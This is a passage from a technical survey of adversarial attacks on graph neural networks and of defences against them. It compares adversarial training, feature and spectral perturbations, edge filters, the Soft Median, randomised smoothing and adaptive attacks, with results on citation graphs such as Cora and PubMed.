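The coefficients of GPRGNN show how training against such rewiring teaches a model to ignore edges. After training with PR-BCD, only $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_2$ and, to a lesser extent, $\gamma_4$ were large, while the odd coefficients were close to zero. A message that travels an even number of steps can return to where it started, so the even terms mostly carry a node's own information back to it. After training with LR-BCD, the model still used information from each node's neighbours. Its clean accuracy on Cora was also higher, at 82.4% compared with 79.9% after training with PR-BCD.

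Neither kind of training is best against both attacks. On Citeseer, with a test budget of 25%, GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD had 70.1% accuracy under LR-BCD and 60.9% under PR-BCD. Training with PR-BCD gave 68.5% and 64.3%, respectively. A defender who expects attackers to rewire whole neighbourhoods would prefer the model trained with PR-BCD, even though it makes less use of the graph.

### Later tests

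The EvA experiments partly replicate these results. A different group ran them, also kept the test nodes out of training, and also found that adversarial training makes both GCN and GPRGNN more robust. The large 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues addresses a different question, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Gosch and colleagues. Its more than 453,000 experiments are transductive, target one node at a time, and leave out attacks designed to defeat each defence's core mechanism.

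In the benchmark, Ngo and colleagues found that the choice of target nodes and the way the attacked model was trained could completely distort how strong an attack appeared. Many earlier studies chose some targets by the model's confidence and others at random, which tends to leave out nodes with many neighbours. These nodes are harder to attack, so Ngo and colleagues included the ten correctly classified nodes with the most neighbours in each experiment.

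### Graph transformers

Graph transformers are even more flexible than GPRGNN, but they make the inner search harder. Many of them use properties such as the shortest distance between two nodes, which jumps from one whole number to another when an edge appears. These jumps give a standard gradient attack no useful gradient, so a model could seem robust only because the attack fails to find its weak points.

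In a September 2025 journal paper, Foth and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for five graph transformers. They replace each discontinuous part of the model with a smooth version that gives the same output on every real graph. For Graphormer, an edge with value 1 counts as a path of length 1 and an edge with value 0.1 as a path of length 10, so an edge with a low value hardly shortens any route. Graphormer normally looks up a learned number for each whole-number distance, and the smooth version interpolates between the learned numbers for the two nearest distances.

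Graph transformers were fragile under these attacks, in some cases more so than ordinary message-passing networks. In the fake-news task, attaching extra users could halve the accuracy by changing just 2% of the edges. Foth and colleagues then used the attacks for adversarial training and report substantially better robustness. They conclude that flexible transformers can learn to be much more robust than classic message-passing networks, which fits the difference between GPRGNN and the GCN.

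Here too, the attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because the search depends on how well the smooth version of the model predicts the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. When Foth and colleagues test the fragility of models without adversarial training, they reduce this risk by running nine attacks and reporting the strongest at each budget. EvA could independently check the results because it doesn't need gradients, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested it on message-passing networks.

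## Which cheaper perturbations can replace worst-case edges during training?

Several methods keep an adversary in the training loop but let it change something other than edges, such as the node features, the hidden representations inside the network, or the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's matrix. These are continuous numbers, so a gradient step can change them directly and the program doesn't have to round the result to whole edges. On a large graph there are also far fewer of them. PubMed has 194 million pairs of nodes but only 9.9 million feature values, and a hidden layer with 16 units adds about 315,000 more. (On a graph as small as Cora, the feature values slightly outnumber the pairs.)

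Reducing the cost is therefore fairly easy. It is much less clear that a model trained against these changes also withstands edge flips.

### How an edge flip moves a hidden vector

Suppose an attacker joins nodes $u$ and $v$. In the first layer of a GCN, before the function $\sigma$, the representation of $u$ moves by

$$\Delta h_u=\frac{W x_v}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}-\Big(1-\sqrt{\tfrac{d_u}{d_u+1}}\Big)\sum_{j}\frac{W x_j}{\sqrt{d_u d_j}}-\Big(\frac{1}{d_u}-\frac{1}{d_u+1}\Big)W x_u$$

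where $x_j$ holds the features of node $j$ and the sum runs over the old neighbours of $u$. The first term brings in the new neighbour, and the other two reduce the weight of everything that was there before. If both nodes had two neighbours, the new one enters with a weight of 1/4. If both had 99, the weight is about 0.01. An edge flip is therefore a large change for a poorly connected node, and most nodes in citation graphs are poorly connected.

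In the five-paper graph, inserting edge 3–5 changes the scores of papers 2 to 5 by −0.04, −0.37, +0.03 and +0.53. Suppose the training adversary may instead change each score directly by up to 0.1. Paper 3 starts at 0.33, so its score never falls below 0.23 and the model never trains on a case like the real attack. Raising the limit to 0.53 would cover the edge flip, but the adversary could then push papers 3 and 4 across the boundary together. No single edge flip can do that, so the model would also train against changes that no attacker could make.

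*GraphDefense* (Wang, Liu and Hsieh, 2019) describes adversarial training on features as equivalent to adversarial training on edges when the perturbation is small. Changing an edge's weight by a small fraction meets that condition, but adding or removing a whole edge at a node with two neighbours does not.

### Features: FLAG and virtual adversarial training

The best-known method of this kind is FLAG, from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*. It leaves the edges alone and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the node features $X$. It starts from random noise $\delta_0$ and takes $M=3$ steps of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss:

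$$\delta_{t}=\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}),y)\big)$$

As in "free" adversarial training for images, each backward pass gives a gradient for the weights as well as for $\delta$. FLAG averages the three weight gradients and then updates the weights once:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y)$$

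where $\tau$ is the learning rate. An update therefore takes three passes instead of the four that an ordinary three-step search needs, and every pass can use the sparse graph. There is no projection, because nobody has established how large a change to a node's features would count as noticeable. The number and size of the steps are the only limit. Kong and colleagues also found that larger perturbations on unlabelled nodes can help.

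Kong and colleagues designed FLAG to reduce overfitting. It raised a GAT's accuracy on the large Products graph from 79.5% to 81.8%, and a GCN's accuracy on the arXiv graph from 71.7% to 72.0%. These accuracies were measured on clean graphs, so the results are not evidence that FLAG protects against edge flips.

Virtual adversarial training also perturbs features, but it uses the change that most alters the model's own predicted probabilities, and it penalises the model for the resulting shift. This doesn't require labels, so it can use unlabelled nodes too. According to *HC-Ref* (2023), one version, BVAT, combines the two ideas by following the loss gradient at labelled nodes and the smoothness of the predictions at unlabelled ones. Another, GraphVAT, also trains the model to keep a perturbed node's prediction similar to those of its neighbours. Kong and colleagues point out that such methods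 need the clean loss and the adversarial loss at the same time, which in practice takes at least twice the memory of ordinary training.

### Hidden representations

Latent adversarial training, which Hongwei Jin and Xinhua Zhang proposed in 2019, perturbs the output $H^{(1)}$ of the first layer:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(A,\,H^{(1)}+\delta)_i,\,y_i\big)$$

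The first layer has already combined each node's features with its neighbours', so a shift in that layer's output can imitate a changed edge better than a shift in the raw features can. The imitation is incomplete because, in a two-layer GCN, flipping an edge changes the aggregation weights in both layers, while the perturbed model still passes messages along the clean edges in the second.

Li and colleagues compared these methods on 1,000 test nodes. The attacker could change as many edges at each target node as that node originally had. The table shows the accuracy of a GCN in percent.

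| Change made during training | Nettack, Cora | Nettack, PubMed | PGD, Cora | PGD, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Random edge dropping | 6.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Features (BVAT) | 12.3 | 9.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 |
| Features (GraphVAT) | 10.4 | 9.3 | 20.7 | 16.3 |
| Hidden layer (latent) | 6.7 | 4.4 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| Edges (PGD) | 10.1 | 8.6 | 45.2 | 62.3 |

Nettack defeats all of these models. Under PGD, training on edges works much better than training on features, though it has the advantage of training on the same kind of attack. Latent training is the weakest of the adversarial methods, and it saves little time because it needs several inner steps per update. The true figures are probably lower, because Li and colleagues designed both attacks against an ordinary GCN and reused the resulting edge flips on the defended models instead of adapting the attacks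 to each one.

### A unified method

*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* argues that changes to edges, features and weights are all special cases of changes to the hidden representations. For edges, the argument is one line of algebra:

$$(A+\Delta_A)XW=AXW+\Delta_A XW=H+\Delta_H$$

This is correct for a single layer with fixed weightings, where every edge change corresponds to some shift $\Delta_H$. But the equation doesn't show how large the shift is, so training on small shifts doesn't necessarily cover edge changes. The paper also defines $\Delta_A$ only for deletions, although attackers usually do more damage with insertions.

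The PerturbEmbedding method has a random version and an adversarial one. The random version adds noise to the hidden representations. In the adversarial version, a second network, the generator, produces the perturbation. It is trained to raise the loss while the GNN is trained to lower it, so an inner gradient search isn't needed. In the experiments with GCN and GAT, the method perturbs only the first layer's output, as in latent adversarial training.

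On clean graphs, the method raises accuracy slightly on Cora, from 87.3% to 88.1%, and by more on Squirrel, a graph in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. A GCN's accuracy on Squirrel rises from 50.7% to 56.5% with the method but falls to 39.0% with adversarial training on edges. The random version did best in 11 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and the adversarial version did best in the other ten. If random noise works as well as adversarially chosen noise, the gains on clean data probably come from regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely.

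The paper also plots results under Metattack and PGD with 5% of the edges changed, and reports a significant improvement in robustness. The random version matches the adversarial one on clean graphs, so it would be useful to know whether it also does under an adaptive attack.

### Spectral adversarial training

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues describe a graph's broad structure, such as groups of papers that mostly cite one another. Li and colleagues keep only the $r$ largest eigenvalues of the GCN's matrix $\hat A$, which gives the low-rank approximation

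$$\hat A\approx U\Lambda U^\top$$

where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues. They use $r=30$ on the small citation graphs and 150 on PubMed. The adversary takes one gradient step on $U$ and one on $\Lambda$:

$$\delta_U=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_U\ell}{\|\nabla_U\ell\|_2},\qquad \delta_\Lambda=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\Lambda\ell}{\|\nabla_\Lambda\ell\|_2}$$

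with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus half the loss with $U$ perturbed and half the loss with $\Lambda$ perturbed.

Matrix perturbation theory links edge flips to changes in the spectrum. If a matrix changes by a small amount $\Delta$, its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ with eigenvector $u_i$ changes by about $u_i^\top\Delta u_i$. Edge flips therefore change the eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The reverse link is weaker, because perturbing the eigenvector matrix $U$ usually makes small changes to the weights between nearly all pairs of nodes, which no set of edge flips can do.

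The method requires little computation. On PubMed, $U$ has only 3 million entries, and each update needs three extra passes. On Li and colleagues' 2,485-node version of Cora, multiplying by the low-rank graph's three factors takes about 12 times as many operations as multiplying by the sparse matrix, but 41 times fewer than multiplying by the dense one. In their timings on the three small graphs, an epoch took only slightly longer than with random edge dropping.

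The results look far better than those for feature perturbations, but most of the improvement doesn't come from the adversary.

| GCN accuracy, in percent | Cora: clean | Nettack | PGD | PubMed: clean | Nettack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 85.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Low-rank approximation only | 78.3 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 69.6 |
| Low-rank approximation and adversary | 84.7 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 75.8 |

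On Cora, the approximation alone accounts for 61 of the 64 points gained under Nettack and 49 of the 63 gained under PGD. The adversary mainly restores the clean accuracy lost to the approximation, and it adds 13.5 points under PGD. An attack on an ordinary GCN tends to alter the small eigenvalues, which the approximation discards. An attacker who knew about the approximation could instead look for edge flips that alter the large eigenvalues, but these experiments don't include such an attack.

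### Graph subspace energy

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, start from an observation about singular values, which for an undirected graph are the absolute values of the eigenvalues of $A$. When they attacked Cora and Citeseer, some of the singular values grew, and stronger attacks made them grow more. They call the sum over a chosen range the graph subspace energy:

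$$\mathrm{GSE}(A)=\sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2}\sigma_i(A)$$

Their inner search looks for a graph that has both a high loss and a high energy. To raise the energy, it adds a constant $\alpha$ to each singular value in the range, keeps the larger ones as they are, and drops the smaller ones:

$$\tilde A=\sum_{i=1}^{k_1}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top+\sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2}(\sigma_i+\alpha)\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the singular vectors. Liu and colleagues choose $\alpha$ using an inequality that bounds how far a given number of changes can move the singular values. If the attacker may change $\Delta$ cells of the adjacency matrix, the inequality suggests $\alpha\le\sqrt{\Delta/n}$. A 5% budget on Cora-ML is 798 cells, which gives a limit of about 0.53.

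Liu and colleagues introduce energy as an alternative to gradient-based attacks, but their main algorithm still takes a gradient step on the whole adjacency matrix before it shifts the singular values. As written, it also has no step that converts the result back to discrete edges. Only a simpler variant, RndGSE, avoids the gradient. It draws random graphs within the budget and trains on the one with the highest energy.

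Computing all the singular values is slow. Liu and colleagues measured 3.9 seconds per epoch on a random graph of 1,000 nodes. If the time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, as is usual for a full decomposition, PubMed would take about eight hours per epoch. A randomised decomposition reduced the 3.9 seconds to 0.1, and the Nyström method, which reconstructs the matrix from a random sample of its columns, reduced it to 0.05. On PubMed, the original algorithm ran out of memory with a 40 GB graphics card, while the Nyström version fitted. But the Nyström version still computes a gradient for the full matrix, so quadratic memory use remains a problem on larger graphs, which Liu and colleagues leave as an open question.

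They tested in the inductive setting. The table gives the accuracy of GPRGNN on Cora in percent, with attacks on 25% of the edges.

| Training | Clean graph | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| LR-BCD | 81.3 | 69.6 | 67.6 |
| PR-BCD | 81.0 | 67.7 | 63.1 |
| RndGSE | 80.8 | 73.3 | 70.3 |
| GSE, full decomposition | 83.4 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| GSE, randomised decomposition | 85.4 | 73.6 | 73.5 |
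| GSE, Nyström | 84.7 | 73.2 | 76.3 |

All four energy methods beat training on block-sampled edges, but part of the gain is higher accuracy overall rather than robustness. After training with the randomised decomposition, an LR-BCD attack lowers accuracy by 11.8 points, the same drop as after training with LR-BCD. The four-point advantage was already there on the clean graph. RndGSE is more interesting because its clean accuracy is ordinary but it loses only 7.5 points under attack.

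There are also reasons for caution. The Nyström model is more accurate under PR-BCD than under LR-BCD, another case in which PR-BCD must have missed a more damaging graph. The advantage nearly disappears on PubMed, where the Nyström model and a model trained with LR-BCD both have 69.3% accuracy under LR-BCD. The reported gain on clean data also depends on the baseline. On Citeseer, the energy method has 76.5% accuracy in both the main comparison and a separate comparison of clean accuracies, but ordinary GPRGNN has 74.4% in the first and 63.6% in the second. The lower figure matches a run without self-training. A gradient-free attack such as EvA would be a good further test of these models.

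### A closed-form worst case, for features

An inner search is unnecessary if a formula gives the worst case directly. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive such a formula, but for changes to node features, not edges. They remove the nonlinear functions from a GCN with $L$ layers, so that a feature change $\Delta X$ changes the output by

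$$\hat A^{L}\,\Delta X\,W$$

where $W$ is the product of all the weight matrices. They then look for the $\Delta X$ of total size $\rho$ that makes this change as large as possible. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat A$ is 1, so multiplying by $\hat A^L$ can't make anything larger. Multiplying by $W$ enlarges a feature change by at most the largest singular value of $W$. Both limits are reached at once by

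$$\Delta X^\star=\pm\rho\,\frac{s}{\|s\|_2}\,w_1^\top,\qquad s_i=\sqrt{d_i}$$

where $w_1$ is the feature direction that $W$ enlarges most. The graph determines how much each node changes, and the weights determine the direction, which is why Mafi and colleagues call this a separation principle.

In the five-paper graph, this perturbation has a different effect from an edge flip. With a single feature, the formula shifts all five papers' scores in the same direction, by 0.48 for papers 2 to 4 and 0.39 for papers 1 and 5 if $\rho$ is 1. A downward shift makes the model misclassify paper 3 but become more confident about paper 5. Inserting edge 3–5 moves the scores of papers 3 and 5 in opposite directions and makes both predictions worse. The two vectors of score changes are almost at right angles, so a model trained to resist one change would learn little about resisting the other.

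The attack based on the formula takes about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora, compared with about 370 for Nettack. With five changed features, it succeeds on 23.0% of targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack. Both attacks change only features in this comparison. The formula doesn't provide a faster search for edges, because its derivation relies on $\hat A$ staying fixed and an edge flip changes $\hat A$.

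Mafi and colleagues also use the formula for training. At each update they estimate $w_1$ with a single step that takes roughly 10,000 multiplications on Cora. They then run the model with the perturbation added and with it subtracted, and penalise any change in the outputs. They can't penalise large weights instead, because smaller weights shrink the differences between class scores and the effect of the attack by the same factor.

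After this training, accuracy under their own attack rose from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on CiteSeer, while clean accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.7 points. On PubMed it rose only from 40.6% to 42.6%. They did not test the models against adaptive attacks in other directions, and they leave edge perturbations to future work.

### Random edge dropping

The cheapest option does away with the adversary and removes random edges. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning*, describe the standard version, DropEdge, which draws a new graph for each pass through the training data:

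$$\tilde A=M\odot A$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and each entry of $M$ is randomly 0 or 1. This adds no passes, and each pass processes fewer edges. DropEdge is meant to improve generalisation and counter over-smoothing, the tendency of node representations in deep GNNs to become too similar. It achieved little as a defence in Li and colleagues' comparison, where they dropped half of the edges.

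Training on random changes minimises the average loss over many graphs, but that average can be low even when the loss on a few of them is very high. In the five-paper graph, the clean loss is 0.88, the average loss over the ten possible flips is 0.93, and the worst flip gives 1.23. If the random flip is always a deletion, the average is 0.84, below the clean loss. One of the four deletions removes edge 3–4, the only link between the two topics, which makes both labelled papers easier to classify. Random edge dropping therefore gives the model a slightly easier problem on this graph, and it never produces the worst flip, which is an insertion.

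Including random insertions would hardly help on a larger graph. On Cora-ML, a random set of 399 flips has about a 0.01% chance of containing any particular flip. Over 3,000 updates, that flip would appear 0.3 times on average, and a damaging combination of several flips would almost never appear. Random changes are more useful at test time in randomised smoothing, the technique behind majority-vote certificates like those of Gosch and colleagues.

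## How do defences without any worst-case search work, and do they hold up?

Some defences don't search for harmful edge flips during training. They remove suspicious edges before the model runs, change how a node combines information from its neighbours, or take a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the graph. An attacker can still search for harmful flips, and a defence that stops the known attacks may fail against an attack designed to get past it.

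### Filtering edges

Jaccard-GCN, one of the oldest of these defences, removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and then trains an ordinary GCN. If $S_u$ and $S_v$ are the sets of words in two papers, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(u,v)=\frac{|S_u\cap S_v|}{|S_u\cup S_v|}$$

and the filter deletes every edge whose similarity is below a threshold. This requires one comparison per existing edge. On PubMed, Jia and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds for filtering and training together, compared with 2.3 seconds for training alone.

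In the five-paper graph, a filter that removes edges between papers with different features deletes the planted edge 3–5. It also deletes the genuine edge 3–4, but paper 3 then scores 0.91 and keeps its correct topic. The filter works well here because each paper's single feature indicates its topic. Real papers on different topics often share words, though. Two papers with 20 words each and one word in common have a similarity of 1/39, or 0.026. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.01 for this filter, so the filter would keep an edge between them.

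SVD-GCN filters the graph as a whole by keeping only the largest singular values of the adjacency matrix, much as the spectral training of Li and colleagues does. This removes the graph's fine detail.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) explains that both filters began with an observation about existing attacks. Earlier attacks tended to join dissimilar nodes, and Nettack's changes mostly affected the small singular values. The cost of adversarial training had little influence on the filters' design. An attacker who knows the filter can restrict the search to edges that pass it.

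### A score from learning theory

KCES, the 2026 filter of Jia and colleagues, chooses edges by a different rule. It averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, as a GCN does, and scales the result to length 1. If two nodes' averaged features have cosine similarity $c$, their entry in a matrix $H$ is

$$H_{uv}=\frac{c\,(\pi-\arccos c)}{2\pi}$$

The complexity of the graph is then $\frac{2}{N}\,y^\top H^{-1}y$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $y$ holds their labels. For an idealised two-layer network, this quantity appears in an upper bound on the test error. KCES groups the nodes by k-means clustering and uses the clusters in place of the true labels.

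The complexity is high when similar nodes have different labels. Two nodes with $c=0.9$ have a complexity of 2.3 if both labels are 1, but 17.5 if one label is 1 and the other is −1. Suppose the labels differ and a planted edge has raised $c$ from 0.3 to 0.9. Deleting the edge reduces the complexity from 17.5 to 4.9, so the edge's score is the difference, 12.6. KCES scores every edge this way and deletes those with the highest scores. It tries deleting between 10% and 90% of the edges and uses the percentage that works best on the validation nodes.

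The score ignores the sign of the change, so an edge that keeps the complexity low can score as high as one that raises it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that high-scoring edges aren't necessarily harmful in a clean graph. But they report that the Metattack poisoning attack shifts the scores upwards, and that deleting high-scoring edges then works better than deleting random ones.

Jia and colleagues give "costly retraining procedures" as a reason for avoiding adversarial training, and they also object to filters without a theoretical basis. Their defence, KCES, needs no training of its own. It took 6.4 seconds on PubMed, including the time to train the GCN, and used hardly any extra memory.

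### Learning to repair the graph

Lee and Park's GPR-GAE trains a separate model, called a purifier, to recognise edges that don't belong. Each training step randomly damages the clean graph by inserting one and a half times as many edges as the graph already has, hiding 20% of all edges, and giving the rest random weights. The purifier learns to give high scores to the original edges and low scores to the inserted ones.

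To score an edge, the purifier describes each endpoint with eight filters. The largest filter combines information from up to seven steps away:

$$H_k=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\gamma_{k,m}\,\hat A^m XW,\qquad k=0,\dots,7$$

The coefficients $\gamma_{k,m}$ are trainable, as in GPRGNN, and can be negative. Here $\hat A$ leaves out each node's link to itself. One filter might emphasise nodes two steps away and suppress direct neighbours, so a neighbour added by an attacker doesn't distort the node's whole representation.

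At test time, the purifier scores the edges, uses the scores as new edge weights, and repeats this up to five times. The classifier, trained only on the clean graph, then receives the weighted graph. Lee and Park prove that the process converges if the purifier always brings two damaged graphs closer together. They measured shrinkage factors between 0.28 and 0.46, but only for graphs with random insertions. Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the final graph resembles the clean one.

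Random changes achieved little as training data for a classifier, but they work for a purifier. This is probably because training a purifier only requires examples of edges that don't fit their surroundings, not the worst combination of flips, and most random edges in a citation graph join papers on different topics. An attacker could respond by adding edges that do fit.

Lee and Park avoid adversarial training because of a conflict between accuracy and robustness, not because of the search. They split the training objective into two parts:

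$$\lambda\cdot(\text{loss on unaffected nodes})+(1-\lambda)\cdot(\text{worst loss on affected nodes})$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of nodes with no changed edge within the model's reach. With a large budget, they argue, the second part teaches the model labels for neighbourhoods that no longer mean anything. With a small budget, the model stays vulnerable to larger attacks. The split is less clean than it looks, because the attacker's choice of graph determines which nodes are affected and therefore $\lambda$ as well. The conflict also seems mild in practice. In their own tests on Cora, adversarial training with PR-BCD lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy by 1.6 points compared with self-training alone. Mujkanovic and colleagues even found that the defences with higher clean accuracy tended to be the more robust ones.

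### An average that ignores outliers

A defence can also keep every edge but limit what a planted one can do. Geisler and colleagues proposed the Soft Median, which replaces the weighted sum in a message-passing layer. For neighbours with representations $x_v$, each a list of $d$ numbers, it computes

$$\mu=\sum_v s_v x_v,\qquad s_v=\frac{\exp\!\big(-c_v/(T\sqrt d)\big)}{\sum_u \exp\!\big(-c_u/(T\sqrt d)\big)}$$

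where $c_v$ is the distance between $x_v$ and the median of the neighbourhood, taken separately for each of the $d$ numbers. The temperature $T$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Suppose a node and its three neighbours have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker links the node to a fourth neighbour with the value −5. The median of the five values is 1.0. With $T=0.2$, the weights are as follows.

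| | | | | | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −5 |
| Distance from the median | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Weight | 0.235 | 0.387 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

The planted edge reduces the ordinary mean from 1.05 to −0.16, which would change the predicted topic, while the Soft Median is 1.03. A higher temperature weakens the protection, and at $T=10$ the Soft Median falls to 0.31.

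The breakdown point of an average is the share of values an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. For the mean, a single value is enough. The Soft Median has a breakdown point of 0.5, the best possible. In this example, its result is still 0.99 when three of seven values are planted at −5, but falls to −5 when five of nine are.

That guarantee helps little when a node has few neighbours. When the attacker inserts edge 3–5 in the five-paper graph, paper 3 combines the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the Soft Median is exactly 0 if all edges count equally. Geisler and colleagues therefore first spread each node's connections through the graph by personalised PageRank and keep the 64 strongest, so that the median has more values to work with. They caution that a high breakdown point doesn't prove adversarial robustness, because an attacker can do damage without moving the average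 arbitrarily far.

The Soft Median's computation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours. On the arXiv graph, training for 500 epochs and then running a 500-step PR-BCD attack took less than two minutes. With a GNN designed for very large graphs, the Soft Median even ran on Papers 100M. An attacker who could change a quarter of a node's edges succeeded against about 30% of nodes on that graph, compared with about 90% without the defence. Geisler and colleagues write that their attacks would suit adversarial training well, but they leave it for future work because of the overhead of the search.

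### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which Gosch and colleagues use for their certificates, takes a majority vote over predictions on noisy copies of the graph. This moves the computation from training to prediction, but people use the method mainly to obtain a guarantee rather than to avoid a search during training.

Their noise levels, 0.6 for dropping an existing edge and 0.01 for adding a missing one, show how the proof works. Suppose an attacker inserts one edge. It is then absent from 60% of the copies, while it would have been absent from 99% of the copies of the clean graph. Apart from that edge, the two sets of copies follow the same distribution. Even if every copy that contains the edge votes against the right class, a class with a share $p$ of the clean votes, up to 99%, keeps at least

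$$\frac{0.6}{0.99}\,p\approx 0.61\,p$$

It is therefore sure to keep its majority if $p$ is above 82.5%. The same reasoning gives thresholds of 69.7% for one deletion and 99.0% for three insertions. The proof doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on any search for bad flips.

The program can only estimate $p$ from a sample, and near 99% a small error can change whether a node gets a certificate. This helps explain why Gosch and colleagues drew 100,000 copies. If each run takes a millisecond, that takes 100 seconds, whereas an ordinary model classifies the graph in one run. The program must draw a new sample whenever the graph changes. Geisler and colleagues warn that the many runs might make smoothing too slow for large graphs.

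A second problem there is that the noise can add far more edges than the graph already has. The arXiv graph has 1.16 million real edges, and adding 1% of the missing ones would add 143 million random edges. Adding fewer makes it harder to certify robustness to more than one inserted edge at these deletion rates.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to test before running any experiments. For most categories, they chose one of the most cited defences.

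| Defence | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | removes edges between dissimilar nodes |
| SVD-GCN | keeps a low-rank version of the graph |
| ProGNN | learns a cleaner graph while training |
| GRAND | trains on randomly masked features and rewards consistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer |
| RGCN | represents nodes by probability distributions and plays down uncertain values |
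| Soft Median | reduces the weight of outlying neighbours |

At the time, researchers usually tested a defence by attacking an ordinary GCN and running the defended model on the resulting graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead attacked each defence directly, with full knowledge of how it worked. They also tuned both the defences and the ordinary GCN to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy.

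A first version of an attack that broke Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour. To succeed, the attack only needed to be limited to edges that the filter would let through. The successful attacks joined papers of different classes as often as attacks on an undefended GCN did, so shared words are a poor sign that two papers belong to the same class.

SVD-GCN took three days, because the gradient through the low-rank approximation is unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation by a weight for each pair of nodes, which estimates how much of a flip survives the filter:

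$$W_{uv}=\tfrac12\,(P_{uu}+P_{vv})$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the directions that the filter keeps. If the filter keeps two directions of the five-paper graph, the weight is 0.17 for the pair 1–5, 0.42 for 3–5 and 0.58 for 2–3. Flips near the middle of the chain, where papers have more neighbours, get through more easily. On Cora-ML the attack likewise joined nodes with many neighbours. With budgets of at most 5% of the edges, it reduced accuracy to 24% in one of the two global settings, evasion and poisoning, and to 9% in the other. Guessing at random among seven topics would give about 14%.

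Attacking ProGNN required dropping a slow, non-differentiable term from the training loss, using several models trained from different random starting points, and beginning from a graph that had already worked against a GCN. In every case, the final test used the complete defence.

Mujkanovic and colleagues compare results across budgets by measuring the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. For attacks on the whole test set, they count only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. Adaptive attacks reduced the measured area by 40% on average. About 60% of the apparent robustness remained, but an undefended GCN has some robustness too, and almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN. Most of the others did about as well as it. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than reported.

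Even among strong attacks, those designed for a specific defence usually damaged it most. Mujkanovic and colleagues took the graphs that most damaged each model and tested them on all the other models. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack made for a model damaged it more than attacks made for the others did.

Most of these experiments used two small graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer, because most of the defences couldn't handle larger ones. A single test on the arXiv graph had a similar result. A filter based on cosine similarity gave some protection against a transferred attack, but did slightly worse than no defence under an adaptive PR-BCD attack.

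### Why the study left out adversarial training

Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded adversarial training for three reasons.

1. It needs the clean graph. In a poisoning attack, the defender has only the tampered graph, and training the model to be stable around that graph might reinforce the attack.
2. An adaptive poisoning attack would have to differentiate through a training run that itself contains an attack at every update, which takes a great deal of computation.
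3. Adversarial training on edges seemed to be an unsolved problem. Its gains so far had come from other techniques such as self-training, so the subject needed a paper of its own.

Only the second reason is about effort, and that effort is required of the researcher who tests the defence, not the defender who trains the model. The third reason held for the shortest time, because Gosch and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, published such a paper in 2023.

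### GPR-GAE against adversarial training

Lee and Park provide the most direct comparison between adversarial training and a defence without a search. They followed the inductive set-up of Gosch and colleagues, trained against attacks on 20% of the edges, and attacked every model adaptively. The table shows percentage accuracy on Cora. The adversarially trained models also used self-training, while the models with GPR-GAE didn't.

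| Model | Clean graph | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 79.4 | 51.2 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| GCN, trained with PR-BCD | 80.3 | 61.6 | 51.7 | 34.6 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 61.3 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 81.4 | 55.6 | 49.4 | 33.1 |
| GPRGNN, trained with PR-BCD | 79.5 | 68.5 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
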